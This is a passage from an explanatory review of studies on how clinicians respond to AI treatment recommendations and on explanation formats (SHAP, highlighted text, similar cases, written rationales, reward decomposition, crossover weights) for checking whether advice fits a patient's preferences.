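| Good candidate | 22% | 5% |

Two-thirds of the physicians who had first thought the woman a poor candidate decided to treat her when the AI recommended it. The AI did not cause all of that change, because 18 percent of physicians with the same first view decided to treat her even when the AI advised against it. The questions also differed. The first asked physicians to rate on a five-point scale whether she was a good candidate, and the last asked whether they would prescribe or refer, yes or no. Subtracting the change that occurred when the AI agreed with physicians' first view leaves a change of about 48 percentage points for advice to treat and 17 for advice not to treat.

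Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may feel pressure to act when a system recommends action, perhaps because they worry about legal liability. But the advice to treat always came with higher certainty than the advice not to treat, so the physicians may have been responding to the certainty instead.

The clinicians also often didn't recognize the AI's influence on them. In the group where 67 percent changed their decisions, only 27 percent said they would have decided differently without the AI. A hospital that asks its doctors whether AI changes their decisions will probably get an underestimate.

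The paper calls a recommendation "misaligned" when it contradicts the physician's first view, not when it conflicts with the patient's values. It also doesn't define a right answer, so a change of mind could be a correction or a mistake. Still, the results suggest that a physician who has correctly judged that a patient would rather avoid medication may give way when the system recommends it. If advice to act is harder to resist than advice not to, the preferences of patients who want less treatment are the most likely to be overridden.

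Two experiments from 2023 used the AI Clinician, the sepsis system trained only to prevent deaths. Nagendran and colleagues, whose team included some of the system's developers, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. When doctors saw the system's suggested doses, their fluid rates differed by an average of 90 milliliters an hour from those of doctors who saw no suggestion. The difference was 85 milliliters an hour when the system also explained which factors mattered most. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

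Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so a change in dosing is not necessarily an error. But the suggestion consisted of two doses and the explanation listed patient measurements, so a doctor would not have learned from either that the system accounts only for survival.

In the second experiment, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud about four patients each, one without AI and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians made the same choice as the AI on both treatments about 42 percent of the time when they could see its advice, and 33 percent of the time when they couldn't.

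A single acceptance rate can mislead because it counts each response as acceptance or rejection, and many clinicians in the recordings did some of both. Seven ignored the AI throughout, three either took or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated, following some parts of the advice and rejecting or delaying others. For instance, one of them was willing to start a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours.

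Clinicians can also negotiate over some preference-sensitive decisions, even when the treatment itself can't be given in part. For example, a man can start with monitoring and keep prostate surgery as a later option. The reasons would have to differ from those in the sepsis study, where clinicians objected that a dose was far too small, that guidelines call for fluids before vasopressors, or that the advice didn't match how they personally practiced. The patient descriptions in that study gave only generic clinical context, so the clinicians had no stated patient wishes to compare with the advice.

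### Credit for mentioning preferences

Language models can discuss a patient's preferences as readily as doses, so trials of doctors using them may be more relevant. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomized 92 physicians to work through up to five cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so the model is now several generations old.

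The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, reports that physicians averaged 43.0 percent with GPT-4 and 35.7 percent without it, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scoring guides gave points for every reasonable answer a panel of experts could think of, so these scores are not failing grades.

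The study planted no errors for physicians to catch, and graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, so a physician who copied a mistake from GPT-4 could still score well. Graders also rated potential harm separately, which partly makes up for this. They judged that 7.7 percent of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent of those without it risked severe harm, so access to the model did not clearly increase or reduce serious mistakes. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

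The scoring did cover patient preferences, but it only gave points for mentioning them. One scoring guide, in the supplement to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covers the case of a 72-year-old woman who develops brief episodes of atrial fibrillation after emergency gallbladder surgery. Physicians had to say whether to start a full-dose anticoagulant, which would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of bleeding, and what would influence the decision. A physician earned 2 of the case's 23 points for naming the patient's preference or tolerance for risk, and another 2 for starting the drug.

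The case doesn't say what the woman prefers, so a physician could earn full credit on both counts by writing "patient preference" and prescribing the anticoagulant anyway. A physician who withheld it because the woman might fear a bleed more than a stroke would lose two points. Basu looked for the same gap between mentioning a value and following it in language models.

In the preprint, Goh and colleagues suggest that language models might help align the values and goals of patients and clinicians, but add that this "has not been experimentally tested", and their own trial didn't test it. They thought that physicians using GPT-4 showed more empathy and considered the patient's circumstances more, but neither was an outcome they had set out to measure.

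Doctors can also fail to use good advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnoses. Their median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody tested why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* treats both trials as only indirect evidence about surgical practice. They are even less direct evidence of how well clinicians check recommendations against patient preferences.

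### Why a poor fit is harder to see than a wrong dose

GPT-4's answer to the atrial fibrillation case contains one mistake of each kind. It describes the woman as having stage II chronic kidney disease, although the case never mentions kidney disease. A physician could catch this by checking the answer against the record. When asked what should influence the decision about the anticoagulant, GPT-4 listed the length and frequency of the episodes, the risk of stroke and the risk of bleeding, but left out the woman's preferences. A physician might notice the omission but could not learn those preferences from the record.

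Clinicians usually check whether the diagnosis is right, the dose is normal and the drug is safe for the patient. A misaligned recommendation, which is medically defensible but conflicts with the patient's preferences, passes all these checks. A clinician who relies on them alone will flag misaligned recommendations no more often than equally sound ones that match the patient's preferences, so her hit rate for misalignment will equal her false-alarm rate, even if she catches every wrong dose.

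Clinicians may be more likely to miss a poor recommendation when it agrees with guidelines. In the interviews for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians wanted AI to confirm decisions already settled by guidelines, and one said this gives extra confidence "when everything matches what you have". They were open to help with reasoning mainly when they thought a case was complex. But a medically simple choice can still depend on the patient's preferences, such as how much risk of bleeding she would accept.

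As systems make fewer medical errors, recommendations that fit the patient's preferences poorly may also make up a larger share of those clinicians should question. Experience catching wrong doses would then prepare clinicians less and less well for the mistakes that remain.

### What meeting the patient could add

Clinicians might still do better with preferences than these experiments suggest, because none of the participants could talk to the patient. A real doctor can ask the woman with atrial fibrillation how she feels about bleeding, but a model won't have that information unless someone has entered it. In the sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, and some considered such information better than anything the AI had. They meant examinations such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded,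 but a clinician who goes to the bedside to settle a disagreement could also ask what the patient wants.

Patients can also catch recommendations that don't fit their preferences. In the example at the start of this section, the clinician missed 8 of the 20 misaligned recommendations. If patients objected to half of those, the clinician and patients together would catch 16, or 80 percent. The experiments measured only how well clinicians caught them.

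Studies of clinicians working without AI give reason to doubt that they would catch recommendations that conflict with patients' preferences. Urologists who had advised men with prostate cancer estimated the men's priorities little better than architects who had never met them. In the Dutch pancreatic cancer study by Graus and colleagues, oncologists had just seen their patients, but their advice rarely matched the wishes of those who wanted only supportive care. Graus and colleagues suggest that optimism about treatment or an unconscious bias toward action may be responsible. They also cite an American study in which almost half of the patients with advanced neuroendocrine tumors, which arise in hormone-producing cells, felt that their treatment goal did not match their physician's.

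These findings concern what doctors knew or advised on their own, so they don't show how many AI recommendations that conflict with patients' preferences the same doctors would catch. Seeing a recommendation might prompt a doctor to ask a question she would otherwise have skipped. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* wanted AI to clarify patients' values so that they could tailor treatment to those values.

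Patients are also less likely to catch what the clinician misses if they hear only the recommendation. A man who doesn't know that monitoring is an option can't say he would prefer it. Patients can serve as a second check only if the clinician describes the alternatives, even when she sees nothing wrong with the AI's choice.

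## Explanations of how the model reached its output

A clinician who sees only "surgery recommended" has little to compare with what the patient wants. Many developers therefore add an explanation of how the model reached its output. The four common formats in clinical decision support are feature attribution, highlighted passages from the patient's record, similar past patients, and written rationales.

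### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each patient characteristic a score for how much it moved a model's output. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies from 2019 to 2024, found that SHAP was the most popular method for health records laid out in tables. Only a minority of the studies reported validation involving clinicians.

SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output, and divides that difference among the patient's characteristics. The effect of one characteristic can depend on the others, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the characteristics could be added.

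Suppose a model predicts that surgery would add 0.10 of cancer control for the man in the prostate example, when the average for all patients is 0.04. His age alone would raise the prediction from 0.04 to 0.06, and his tumor's size alone would raise it to 0.07. Age therefore adds 0.02 if it is counted first and 0.03 if it is counted second, an average of 0.025. Size adds 0.03 or 0.04, an average of 0.035. The two averages add up to 0.06, the difference between his prediction and the average for all patients.

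This chart would explain one outcome. A developer could instead apply SHAP to the recommendation itself, measured as surgery's overall score minus monitoring's. If surgery costs every patient the same 0.50 of function, two systems with different weights on cancer control would produce these results:

| System's weight on cancer control | Contribution of age | Contribution of tumor size | Surgery's lead | Recommendation |
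|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.0225 | +0.0315 | +0.04 | Surgery |
| 0.6 | +0.0150 | +0.0210 | −0.14 | Monitoring |

The systems recommend opposite treatments, but both charts list tumor size first and age second, and both factors favor surgery. The system's weight never appears as a factor because it is the same for every patient, and SHAP scores only what differs between them. If a system took each patient's own weight as an input, SHAP could score it like any other characteristic, and the clinician could see whether it had affected the recommendation.

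Feature attribution can help a clinician judge whether a prediction about one outcome is based on sensible factors. But in its usual form, it doesn't show how much weight the patient or the system gives each outcome, or give the outcomes of the option the system rejected.

Doctors can see that a model relied on something odd only if developers show the list of influential features unaltered. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) turned feature attributions into sentences for doctors diagnosing sudden loss of consciousness. Each sentence cited two features as the reason for the diagnosis. If one of the most influential features was not on a list that medical experts had drawn up beforehand, the team replaced it with a less influential feature from that list. This probably made the sentences read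 more sensibly, but it also kept doctors from seeing when the model had relied on something odd.

### Highlighted passages

When the input is a written note, a system can mark the words that influenced its output. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, built two explanations of this kind for a model that reads an intensive care admission note and predicts whether the patient will die in the hospital. The first used LIME, a method that removes or alters words and observes how the prediction changes. It colored words orange or blue depending on which outcome they supported. The second used the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word, and marked the top 30 percent of words in a single color.

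For the man with prostate cancer, the system might highlight his age, the size of the tumor, and perhaps a sentence recording that he dreads incontinence. Highlighting that sentence would lead the clinician to the patient's own account of what matters to him, provided that somebody had written it down. If it were not highlighted, she would have reason to suspect that it had no effect. Either way, she would not learn how much cancer control the system would give up to preserve his continence.

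The attention version gives weaker clues. Of the 32 clinical practitioners who tried both versions, 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. It sometimes highlighted words such as "of" and "with".

### Similar patients

A third format shows earlier cases that resemble the current one. Hou and Wang's software converted each admission note into a list of numbers and retrieved the three patients whose numbers were closest. It searched only among patients whose outcome matched the prediction, so for a patient predicted to die, a clinician would see three similar patients who had died and none who had survived.

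In the prostate example, the same design might show three men of about the same age, with similar scans, who did well after surgery. Their records could help the clinician judge the expected outcomes, especially if they described continence and sexual function. But three cases are too few to estimate a risk. If surgery left 30 percent of such men incontinent, three men picked at random would all be continent about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The clinician would also need to see similar men who had chosen monitoring.

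Men with matching records can want opposite treatments. But if an earlier patient's record included the reasons for his choice, those reasons could start a useful conversation.

### Written rationales

A language model can write reasons for its own recommendation or for another model's prediction. Hou and Wang used GPT-4 to explain the mortality model's predictions. They gave GPT-4 six sample notes with their outcomes, then the patient's note, and asked for the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome. GPT-4 had not made the prediction, so its reasons made a plausible case for the result but did not show how the mortality model had reached it.

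Of the four formats, only a rationale could contain everything the preference check requires. It could include the chance of incontinence with surgery and with monitoring, the fact that the recommendation weights cancer control nine times as heavily as function, and the fact that this patient's priorities favor monitoring. A rationale might more often include only a conclusion such as "the benefits of surgery outweigh the risks", without the weights behind it. Even an explicit weight would need testing, because a model's stated reasons do not always determine its answer.

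Clinicians may not read a rationale closely enough to find the relevant sentence. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. The clinicians tended to scan the output for a single cue that confirmed what they thought, then move on. They examined the reasoning more critically when the researchers laid it out visually.

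### What clinicians like and what they accept

In Hou and Wang's survey of 32 participants, 15 preferred written rationales overall, 12 preferred LIME, and nobody ranked attention highlights first. Eighteen said rationales enhanced their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Explanations that showed similar patients did comparatively well on trust but came last for use in real clinical settings. Most participants were nurses, and only about 9 percent were doctors.

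Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to make sure that none contained obviously wrong or irrelevant information. This was a sensible way to compare the formats at their best, but it left participants few mistakes to notice, so a format's popularity doesn't show that it makes mistakes easier to catch.

People also like explanations that agree with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular professionals, participants strongly supported SHAP, and many said the factors it highlighted matched their clinical experience, though one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* also collected opinions, in this case from 10 clinicians considering whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. A match with clinical experience is some reassurance that a recommendation is medically sound, but not that it suits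 the patient.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) measured how much explanations changed doctors' decisions. The 63 surgeons and physicians had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision, saw the system's advice, and decided again. The system presented its result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each format covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order.

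They used a measure called weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. If she first orders two units of blood, the system recommends four and she settles on three, the weight is 0.5. The averages were:

| Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
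| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences were statistically significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. Usability scores also rose, from 60 out of 100 with the result alone to 69 with SHAP and 73 with the clinical explanation. Doctors who trusted the system more, or found it more satisfying or usable, tended to accept more of its advice.

Acceptance is desirable only when the advice is good. The list of patient features that Jacobs and colleagues tested did not protect clinicians from wrong antidepressant recommendations. Explanations also do not always increase acceptance. In the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues, they barely changed how much the AI's advice influenced doctors.

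Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found that clinicians may not mind much if an explanation is wrong. They interviewed 14 experts from Australian intensive care, seven doctors and seven nurses. The participants saw cases from a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Every warning was correct, but two explanation methods gave different reasons for it. For one patient, only one method listed the vital sign that had set off the warning.

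This disagreement did not greatly worry the participants as long as the alerts were accurate. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and when first learning to trust a tool, and less once they knew it well. That is reasonable for warnings, because staff soon find out whether the patient gets worse. But if a tool that recommends treatments forecasts cancer control accurately for years, clinicians might come to trust it and stop reading its explanations, even if it weighs cancer control against function in a way that suits few of their patients.

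### Persuasion when the AI is wrong

A dermatology study with nearly 800 participants tested explanations of both right and wrong advice. Nature Medicine published it in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments.

In the first, 623 laypeople looked at 12 skin images and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the images and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyze images. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

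| Format | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons gave better results overall because the AI was usually right. Laypeople scored 4.8 points higher with written reasons than with the prediction alone when the advice was correct, and 6.5 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of accuracy, showing the prediction alone would be better for any AI that was right less than about 58 percent of the time.

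Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's written reasons seldom contained invented details and often cited real but ambiguous features of the image. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, GPT-4V's reason was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A rationale for prostate surgery could similarly mislead through what it emphasizes, even if every statement in it is true.

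In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, naming the three most likely diagnoses for each image. With the AI's help, the share who put the right condition first rose by 21.5 percentage points. Written reasons produced the smallest gain, 17.7 points, but the difference from showing the prediction alone was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format.

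This resistance is less impressive than it looks because the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Without AI, they put the right condition first only 11.5 percent of the time. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 images, so at that rate a physician would have got about 0.3 of those images right without it. A layperson, who was right 69.7 percent of the time without AI and saw two wrong predictions, would have got about 1.4 right. Better evidence that expertise helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were right only when the AI was.

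Some physicians saw the AI's answer with written reasons before making their own diagnosis, and others made their own diagnosis first. The share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher in the first group, but the two groups did not differ in average final accuracy.

Xu told Columbia that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. He adds, in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled. Doctors may be the less experienced users when judging a patient's priorities. Urologists estimated their patients' priorities little better than architects did, so medical training might not protect them from a fluent rationale that gives cancer control too much weight. The dermatology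 study did not test this, but it is a reason for clinicians to ask what matters to the patient before opening the recommendation, so they can compare it with the patient's answer.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of why explanations so often fail. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In its standard example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the route, so anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI instead gave a chart of the parts of the maze that most influenced it, the person would still have to solve the maze from the beginning.

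One paper compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not let the person verify the AI's answer, and the team did not outperform both the person and the AI alone. These include the sepsis experiment in which clinicians negotiated with the AI. In five cases, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

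The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and others might have classified them differently. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could improve a clinician's decisions without making them better than the AI's.

Choosing a treatment is more like a variation on the maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the shortest route to the recommended exit shows that the route exists, but not that the routes to the other two are longer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help and that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. They did not test the prediction, but the logic is sound. Likewise, if a SHAP chart or a rationale covers only surgery, a clinician can't tell from it whether monitoring would suit the patient better, however accurate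 it is.

If the clinician has all four outcome scores, she can check the arithmetic that leads from a patient's preferences to a recommendation, even though the preferences themselves have no correct answer to verify. Fok and Weld distinguish problems with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgment, such as aesthetic ones. No explanation can prove how much a man should mind incontinence, but he can decide that for himself.

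Researchers have put great effort into making explanations faithful to how the model works, but Fok and Weld consider this less important for a single decision than whether the person can check the result. Even a perfectly faithful SHAP chart would not let the clinician compare the two treatments.

A flaw in an explanation doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong because, as Fok and Weld point out, an AI can be right for the wrong reason. If a rationale for surgery ignores sexual function, the clinician should distrust it, but surgery may still be the better choice for a man who gives cancer control a weight of 0.9. She has to work out the answer herself, so the faulty rationale has saved her no time.

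### Catching errors about outcomes

The best argument for these formats is that an explanation of the model's reasoning can expose a bad forecast, and the preference check depends on sound forecasts as well as on the patient's values. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes works. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but the highlighted area lies outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

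Similar errors could affect a treatment recommendation. In the embolism case, if the feature list omitted the patient's history of bleeding, Dr. Parker would know that PE-TER might have underestimated the danger of the anticoagulant. In the prostate example, suppose the system rates function after surgery at 0.80 instead of 0.40 because it has the man's age as 48 when he is 68. His age would appear near the top of the list, and the urologist could correct it. With function at 0.80, surgery would be rated better for anyone whose weight on cancer control is above 0.5, but the correct threshold is 0.83. Correcting the age would therefore change which treatment is rated better for any man whose weight is between 0.5 and 0.83.

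Some evidence suggests that explanations can improve medical judgment. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 84.0 percent with the AI's predictions alone and 86.3 percent with explanations added. In the study by Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when she is unsure of a forecast can look for a better one before discussing it with the patient.

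These explanations help clinicians catch only the errors they make visible. A clinician reading a list of factors can notice a wrong age or a missing illness. If those facts are right but the model's estimate of how often surgery causes incontinence at age 68 is wrong, the list may still look sensible.

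## Explanations that show the trade-off between options

Even an accurate list of the factors behind a recommendation for surgery can leave the clinician with no information about monitoring. Other explanation formats put the options side by side, or show how much of one outcome the system would trade for another. A developer could build all of them from outcome scores like the four in the prostate example.

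### A table of outcomes with no recommendation

The simplest format lists what each option is likely to do and leaves the choice open:

| | Cancer control | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Monitoring | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The clinician can ask the patient whether he thinks surgery's gain in cancer control is worth the loss of function. She doesn't need the system's weights for these outcomes, because it hasn't ranked the options.

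A score of 0.40 means little to a patient, so the display may have to show how many patients would have each outcome. An icon array does this with a grid of 100 small figures. If surgery left 30 men in 100 incontinent, 30 figures would be a different color, and a second grid would show the result of monitoring.

A table can still hide a value judgment inside a column. The function score combines continence and sexual function, so somebody had to decide how much each of them counts. Suppose it is a plain average:

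| | Continence | Sexual function | Function (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Monitoring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A man who doesn't mind losing sexual function would lose 0.35 by choosing surgery. The first table puts his loss at 0.50.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let people verify an AI's answer. This favors outcome tables, which show the clinician the expected outcomes of every option. The nearest clinical evidence comes from the trials of Joint Insights, but they did not test whether anyone caught a poor recommendation.

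Patients may also prefer that the software not suggest an answer. In two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, potential patients read about a physician who used AI while making a diagnosis. They trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had supplied only analyses or visualizations, and some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician. These results concern trust, so they don't show that physicians decide better without a recommendation. Even without one, a urologist who assumes that every man mainly wants a cure could read the outcome table and recommend surgery to a patient with other priorities.

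### A recommendation with its weights

A system that recommends a treatment can show its weights: "Surgery is recommended. Cancer control counts for 90 percent of the score and function for 10 percent." If a patient has told his clinician that he dreads incontinence, these weights give her a reason to question the advice.

Some doctors want this kind of information. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a study in which Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about AI for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal the tool's decisions were, which is largely a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. But wanting this information doesn't mean they would use it well.

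A developer could provide the usual explanations without disclosing how much weight the system gives to an outcome such as cancer control. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two levels of explainability. The first is how a system reaches its conclusions in general, which can be shown by ranking the inputs that matter most. The second is which features mattered for one patient. Both levels, as described, are about inputs, so neither would reveal a fixed weight on cancer control, which is not an input.

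A disclosed weight can also look more exact than it is, because its size depends on how the system scores the outcomes. Suppose the developers rescore each outcome so that the better treatment gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. Surgery now scores 1 for cancer control and 0 for function, and monitoring scores the reverse. To keep the same trade-off, each weight has to absorb the size of the original gap:

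- Cancer control: 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09
- Function: 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05

These are 64 and 36 percent of the total. The system still recommends surgery for the same reason, but the display would now show 64 percent for cancer control instead of 90. A patient who says cancer control is "about two-thirds of it" would seem to agree with the second display and disagree with the first. The clinician can compare the patient's weight with the system's only if both use the same scale, so in practice the display has to show the outcome scores too.

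Many systems have no explicit weight to disclose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes work by Bica and colleagues that models an expert's reward in terms of preferences over alternative outcomes and uses those preferences to explain the trade-offs behind the expert's actions. A similar method could be applied to a system that imitates doctors, though it would only estimate the weights that best fit past decisions.

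### Splitting the score by outcome

Reward decomposition gets around this problem by keeping the outcomes separate from the start. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, illustrate the idea with a game in which the total reward is the reward for each piece of fruit plus a cost for lightning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain why a program prefers one action to another. It works in four steps:

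1. Before training, the designer sorts the rewards into named types, such as cancer control and function.
2. After each action, the program receives a separate reward for each type. The total reward for taking action a in situation s is R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a), where c runs over the types.
3. The program learns a separate forecast of future reward for each type, Q_c(s,a).
4. It adds up these forecasts and takes the action with the highest total.

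The program still pursues the same total as before, but a clinician can now see its parts. For the system that gives cancer control a weight of 0.9, the prostate example comes out like this:

| | Cancer control | Function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.855 | 0.040 | 0.895 |
| Monitoring | 0.765 | 0.090 | 0.855 |
| Surgery minus monitoring | +0.090 | −0.050 | +0.040 |

With a weight of 0.6, the bottom row would be +0.060, −0.200 and −0.140. The SHAP charts for these two systems listed the same factors in the same order, but here the loss of function is four times as large in one system as in the other.

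However, the figures combine forecasts with weights. A clinician who sees only "−0.050" can't tell whether the system predicts that surgery will do little harm to function, or predicts a great deal of harm but gives that harm little weight. If the display also shows the unweighted loss of 0.50, she can divide 0.050 by 0.50 to get the weight of 0.1.

The full breakdown becomes hard to read when there are many outcomes, so Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced the "minimum sufficient explanation", built around the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose surgery's weighted advantages over monitoring are +0.08 for cancer control, +0.03 for less worry and +0.01 for fewer tests, and its disadvantages add up to −0.09. Cancer control and worry are enough to outweigh the disadvantages, so the explanation leaves out the tests. This summarizes the system's reasons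 fairly, but because the system's weights determine which outcomes are omitted, a man who dreads repeated biopsies would not see the advantage that matters most to him.

People can infer a program's objectives from such displays, at least in games. In an experiment reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which of two kinds of reward a program weighted more heavily, in a highway driving task and a version of Pac-Man. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score each participant's judgments. Reward decomposition improved the scores in both settings. Adding a summary of the program's behavior in selected situations did not improve them further overall, although it helped in the driving task when the rewards were nearly equal.

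This task tests understanding fairly directly, because working out that a program gives more weight to ordinary pills than to power pills resembles working out that a treatment system gives more weight to cancer control than to function. But participants did not have to compare the program's priorities with anyone's preferences, and none of the choices concerned a patient.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) also studied understanding in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They divided 124 people among four conditions in a strategy game to compare reward bars with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input the program focused on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* concludes from this work that reward-based explanations may help laypeople see how objectives shape a program's decisions, but that people need something more before they can act on them.

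Decomposition can show only the outcomes that the designer included. The AI Clinician for sepsis was trained on survival alone, so its chart would have a single bar, which would at least make it easy to see that other outcomes were left out.

### The crossover weight

A crossover display leaves out the system's weight and gives the point at which the answer changes: "Surgery is better only if cancer control counts for more than 83 percent." If G is the gain in cancer control and L is the loss of function, the crossover weight is

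L / (L + G) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) = 0.83

The clinician then needs to know only whether her patient is above or below that figure.

Few patients think of their priorities as percentages, and the 83 percent depends on the scoring just as the disclosed weight does. In the rescored version, each treatment gets 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other, so the crossover is always 50 percent. The clinician can then ask more simply whether this gain in cancer control matters more to the patient than this loss of function. With two treatments and two outcomes, that question can replace the percentage, as long as the patient understands how large the gain and the loss are.

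A single crossover is misleading when there are more than two outcomes. For example, with the separate scores for continence and sexual function, consider two men who both give cancer control a weight of 0.8. The first gives his remaining 0.2 to continence. With surgery, he gains 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 on cancer control and loses 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 on continence, so he should choose surgery. The second gives his remaining 0.2 to sexual function. He gains the same 0.08 but loses 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, so he should choose monitoring. The display would favour monitoring for both men because it gives equal weight to the two kinds of function.

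Uncertainty in the forecasts also makes the crossover uncertain. If the gain in cancer control could be between 0.05 and 0.15 and the loss of function between 0.40 and 0.60, the crossover could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92. The display should show this range. A man at 0.6 should still choose monitoring, but for a man at 0.8 the answer depends on which forecasts are right, and the clinician should tell him so.

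The case for crossover displays rests mostly on this arithmetic. The reward decomposition experiments suggest that people can read relative priorities from a chart, but none tested whether people can find the point at which a choice would change.

### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation puts the same information into a sentence: "The system would recommend monitoring if function mattered more." The clinician can see that the recommendation depends on a value judgment and which way a change in priorities would shift it, but not how large the change must be. In this case, the weight on function would have to rise from 10 to 17 percent.

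Most contrastive explanations in medical AI change a fact about the patient instead. For the same man, the explanation might be that the system would recommend monitoring if his tumor were smaller. With a weight of 0.9 on cancer control, the recommendation switches to monitoring when surgery's gain in cancer control drops below about 0.056, because 0.9 × 0.056 roughly equals the weighted loss of function. This explanation could help the clinician check the forecast, but the man can't change the size of his tumor, and the explanation doesn't show the weight of 0.9.

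In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of explanation, which researchers call counterfactual. Their model estimated the risk that a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. To explain a high-risk alert, their software replaced as few of the patient's measurements as possible with values from other patients to bring the estimated risk below a threshold. One explanation was that a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplementary oxygen and higher blood pressure would have taken the patient out of the high-risk group.

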